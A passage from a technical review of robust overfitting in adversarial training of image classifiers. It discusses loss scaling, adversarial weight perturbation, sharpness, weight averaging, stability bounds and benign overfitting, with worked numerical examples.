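| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 28.01 → 20.39 | 23.61 → 18.41 |
| | Loss scaling | 20.09 → 18.14 | 13.41 → 11.35 |
| | Weight perturbation | 31.27 → 30.57 | 25.66 → 25.28 |

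On CIFAR-10, loss scaling nearly eliminates the decay under PGD, but it is not a real remedy, because under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than after ordinary training, even at its best checkpoint. Yu and colleagues expected this weakness and used loss scaling only to investigate the cause of the decay. The result also shows that a flat curve of robust accuracy is weak evidence when it is measured with a weak attack.

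Weight perturbation does much better under AutoAttack. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under that attack by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 8.2 points at the last. The gain at the best checkpoint is 6.2 points under PGD, so PGD overstates the benefit here too.

Yu and colleagues count a loss as small if it is below a fairly high threshold, which on CIFAR-10 is 1.5, or a probability of 22% for the correct class. Raising the threshold reduced the decay further, but above 1.5 the network became less robust, and training eventually collapsed. When they instead lowered the loss on small-loss pictures, the decay remained and robustness got worse.

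*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured how closely a ResNet-18 fits its training images with and without this weight perturbation. In ordinary adversarial training, more than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5 after the first drop in the learning rate. With weight perturbation, the share was 20% at epoch 200, and the average probability of the correct class was still about 0.4.

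Would Fu and Wang's theory predict these improvements? Removing well-fitted pictures stops their errors from reaching zero, so it could preserve the regularising effect of Ξ(t), as early stopping does. Weight perturbation is different. Consider a linearised network with squared loss, leaving out the attack on the inputs. If the weights move by c times the loss gradient, the errors r become (I + cΘ)r, and training follows

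dr/dt = −Θ(I + cΘ) r

The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ now shrinks at a rate of λ + cλ² instead of λ. The network still ends at the standard solution but reaches it sooner. The speed-up is greatest for patterns with large eigenvalues, so the functions learned during training may be more robust, but the perturbation would not prevent a later decline. The fading of Ξ(t) therefore does not explain the small gap between the best and last checkpoints in the table.

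### Sharp minima

Weight perturbation was originally a test of a different explanation, based on the sharpness of minima. A minimum of the training loss is sharp if small changes in the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they do not. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, because their loss is more likely to stay low on slightly different data.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the robust loss becomes sharper around the current weights as robust overfitting sets in. Networks from more robust training methods also tended to be at flatter minima. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) intervened directly in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the work that Yu and colleagues adapted. Their method perturbs the weights to raise the loss on the whole batch instead of only on small-loss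 pictures:

min over w, max over v, of Σ_i [ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x_i + δ_i, y_i) ]

Here v is a limited-size change in the weights. The success of this approach doesn't show that flatness itself prevents the decay, because the perturbation also keeps the training loss higher. An experiment to separate the two effects would have to change the flatness without changing how closely the network fits its training images.

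Feng and Paudice found that sharpness can fall during long adversarial training. Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with the perturbed images held fixed. In standard training with a constant step size η, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it. If the curvature h of a quadratic loss exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, because each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh.

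In adversarial training, sharpness also rises at first, but then oscillates with a downward trend and ends well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this on CIFAR-10 with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. When they perturbed the training images randomly instead of adversarially, a convolutional network showed the same sharpness curve as in standard training. The downward trend therefore comes from the attack, not simply from training data that change at every step.

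Feng and Paudice explain the difference with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts b(a + z) for an input z. The only training example has input z = 0 and target 0. In standard training, the loss is zero if either weight is zero, and gradient descent with a large step can end near a = 0 with a large b, where the sharpness is just below 2/η. In adversarial training, the attacker can move z by up to c, so the loss is zero only if the slope b is zero, where the sharpness is (|a| + c)². They prove that training ends with a small a, so the final sharpness is at most of order η + c². In this model, adversarial training flattens the function, which also flattens the loss.

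These results are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which sharpness rises and robustness falls. However, Feng and Paudice do not report robust test accuracy alongside the sharpness curves, so their networks may not have overfitted in the usual way. They also used squared loss, the full training set at every step and a constant step size, whereas most runs in which robust accuracy decays use cross-entropy, small batches and a falling learning rate. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, measured sharpness with quantities that do not depend on the scale of the weights.

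A drop in the learning rate η could let gradient descent settle in minima that were previously too sharp, because dividing η by ten raises the sharpness limit of 2/η tenfold. The timing of robust overfitting fits this explanation, but in Feng and Paudice's adversarial runs sharpness was eventually well below the limit, so the limit may not have been what kept the network out of sharper minima.

### The learning rate and the balance between attacker and learner

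*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner. The two are roughly balanced while the learning rate is high. When the rate drops, the learner becomes much better at memorising, but the attack does not become correspondingly stronger. The learner then memorises non-robust features, which help predict the training labels but are easy for an attacker to change. Wang and colleagues restored the balance by restricting the learner or strengthening the attack, and report that this prevented robust overfitting even in very long runs.

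This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the damage comes from images whose loss becomes small after the learning rate drops. But robust accuracy also decays under smooth schedules, so a low learning rate is a more plausible condition for memorisation than a sudden drop.

Weight averaging gives some of the benefit of a lower learning rate without letting the network fit individual pictures so closely. Training itself is unchanged, but the final network uses an average of the weights from many points in training, which reduces the random fluctuations that large steps cause.

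In the kernel approximation, averaging acts as a regulariser. A linearised network's output is linear in its weights, so averaging the weights also averages the outputs. Standard training for a time T leaves a fraction e^(−λT) of the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ. Averaging the weights from time 0 to T leaves

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If λT = 10, averaging leaves 10% instead of 0.005%, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1/T leaves 9%. Fu and Wang's theory therefore predicts that averaging would slow the decay, for the same reason that early stopping helps. The effect is not specific to adversarial training, and it would also disappear as T goes to infinity.

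Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with self-distillation in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*. Across several datasets and attacks, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. Gains in both are evidence against the idea that preventing the decay merely trades clean accuracy for robustness. But because the two methods were used together, these results do not show how much weight averaging contributed.

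Data augmentation should also make memorisation harder, because the network rarely sees the same picture twice. Yet Rice and colleagues found that augmentation alone did no better than early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that augmentation could improve robust accuracy substantially when combined with weight averaging. One of their Wide ResNets reached 64.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but it also trained on generated pictures, so this figure does not isolate the effect of augmentation. In the kernel formula, altered copies count as additional training inputs, and any benefit would come from fitting labels at more points, not from preserving Ξ(t).

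### Stability bounds

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes the model only slightly. Stable algorithms generalise well, because a model that hardly depends on any single example cannot have memorised it. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) uses this idea to bound the gap between robust training and test loss. "Diffusion" here refers to several computers that train on separate data and repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours', not to image generation.

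For one computer, N training examples, T steps of size μ and an attack budget ε, their bound on the expected gap is

2 L_w · μT · ( L_wx ε + L_w/N )

L_w limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_wx limits how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. The bound holds only for convex losses and small enough steps.

The term with ε arises because a small change in the weights can completely change the attacker's perturbation. Two nearly identical models can then have noticeably different gradients on the same example. Each step can push the models apart by up to 2μL_wx ε, and the bound sums these contributions over all T steps.

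Hosseini and colleagues tested the prediction with logistic regression on synthetic data. Ten computers had ten examples each, with 200 coordinates per example and 10% of the labels flipped. The gap between robust training and test loss grew with both the attack budget and the number of steps. It was smaller when the computers were well connected than when they trained alone.

Longer training also reduces the training loss, and the theory suggests a compromise. If we ignore constants and a term that depends only on the step size, the bound on the total excess loss is

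μT (ε + 1/N) + 1/(μT)

This is smallest when μT = 1/√(ε + 1/N). With 50,000 examples, the best value of μT is about 224 without an attack and about 6 with ε = 0.03. Hosseini and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping.

However, the point that minimises an upper bound on the test loss need not minimise the test loss itself. The true gap between training and test performance could stay small while the bound on it grows. Even if the gap does grow, robust test accuracy need not fall. If robust training accuracy rises from 50% to 90% while robust test accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, the gap widens from 5 to 35 points, but the network has become more robust on new data.

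The bound also doesn't account for how well the most effective remedy, more data, works. More data reduces only the term L_w/N, so the term with ε would keep growing with training time even if the training set were unlimited. But in the experiments with generated images, more data removed nearly all of the decay over thousands of epochs. The bound may be correct but too loose to explain those results. It also doesn't support attributing the decay to a fading regulariser, since the attack's contribution to the bound grows with time.

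### When memorising is harmless

Memorising does not always reduce robustness. In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including incorrect ones, and still predicts well on new data. Jinghui Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that this can also happen under adversarial training. Their inputs are scattered randomly around two centres, one for each class, and some training labels are wrong. For moderate perturbations, an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit this noisy training data and still achieve nearly the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack.

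A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose there are 100 training inputs with 10,000 coordinates each. The class centres are at μ and −μ, where μ has length 8, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Ten of the labels are wrong. Let the weight vector w be the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights is in the direction of w.

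The 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones together contribute 80μ to w, a vector of length 640. The noise contributes a vector of length about 1,000, so w has a length of about 1,190. On a new input, the margin averages 80 × 64 = 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 1,190. An ℓ2 attack of size 1 lowers the margin by about 1,190, and the classifier is still correct more than 99.9% of the time.

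The same classifier also fits the wrong labels. Each training input adds its own squared length, about 10,000, to its margin, which is more than the roughly 5,200 that a wrong label subtracts. After an attack of size 1, the margin on a wrongly labelled example averages about 3,700, roughly three standard deviations above zero. The classifier has memorised the errors, but the memorised noise has almost no effect on new inputs because its direction is nearly unrelated to theirs.

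Whether this is harmless depends on the attack. Suppose μ lies along a single coordinate and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.1. The weights on the other 9,999 coordinates come from noise, but together they let the attacker lower the margin by about 8,000. Robust accuracy on new inputs falls below 1%, while clean accuracy stays above 99.9%. The attack would barely affect a classifier that used only the informative coordinate.

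The classifier in this example comes from a single step, and further adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks would reduce many of the noisy weights. But the example shows why Li and Li's network can be accurate on clean inputs and fragile under attack. Memorised noise that rarely affects an ordinary prediction can still give an attacker many small weights to exploit.

The number of coordinates also matters. In the example, the training inputs are about 140 apart, so an attack of size 1 on a new input cannot reach any of them. Peng and Yang's negative result relies on many training inputs being within reach. CIFAR-10 fits neither setting well, because it has far more training pictures than coordinates, but different pictures are usually much further apart than the attack budget. We therefore cannot conclude from either theorem whether memorising CIFAR-10 pictures should be harmless. The evidence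 that it does harm comes from the experiments on hard and small-loss pictures.
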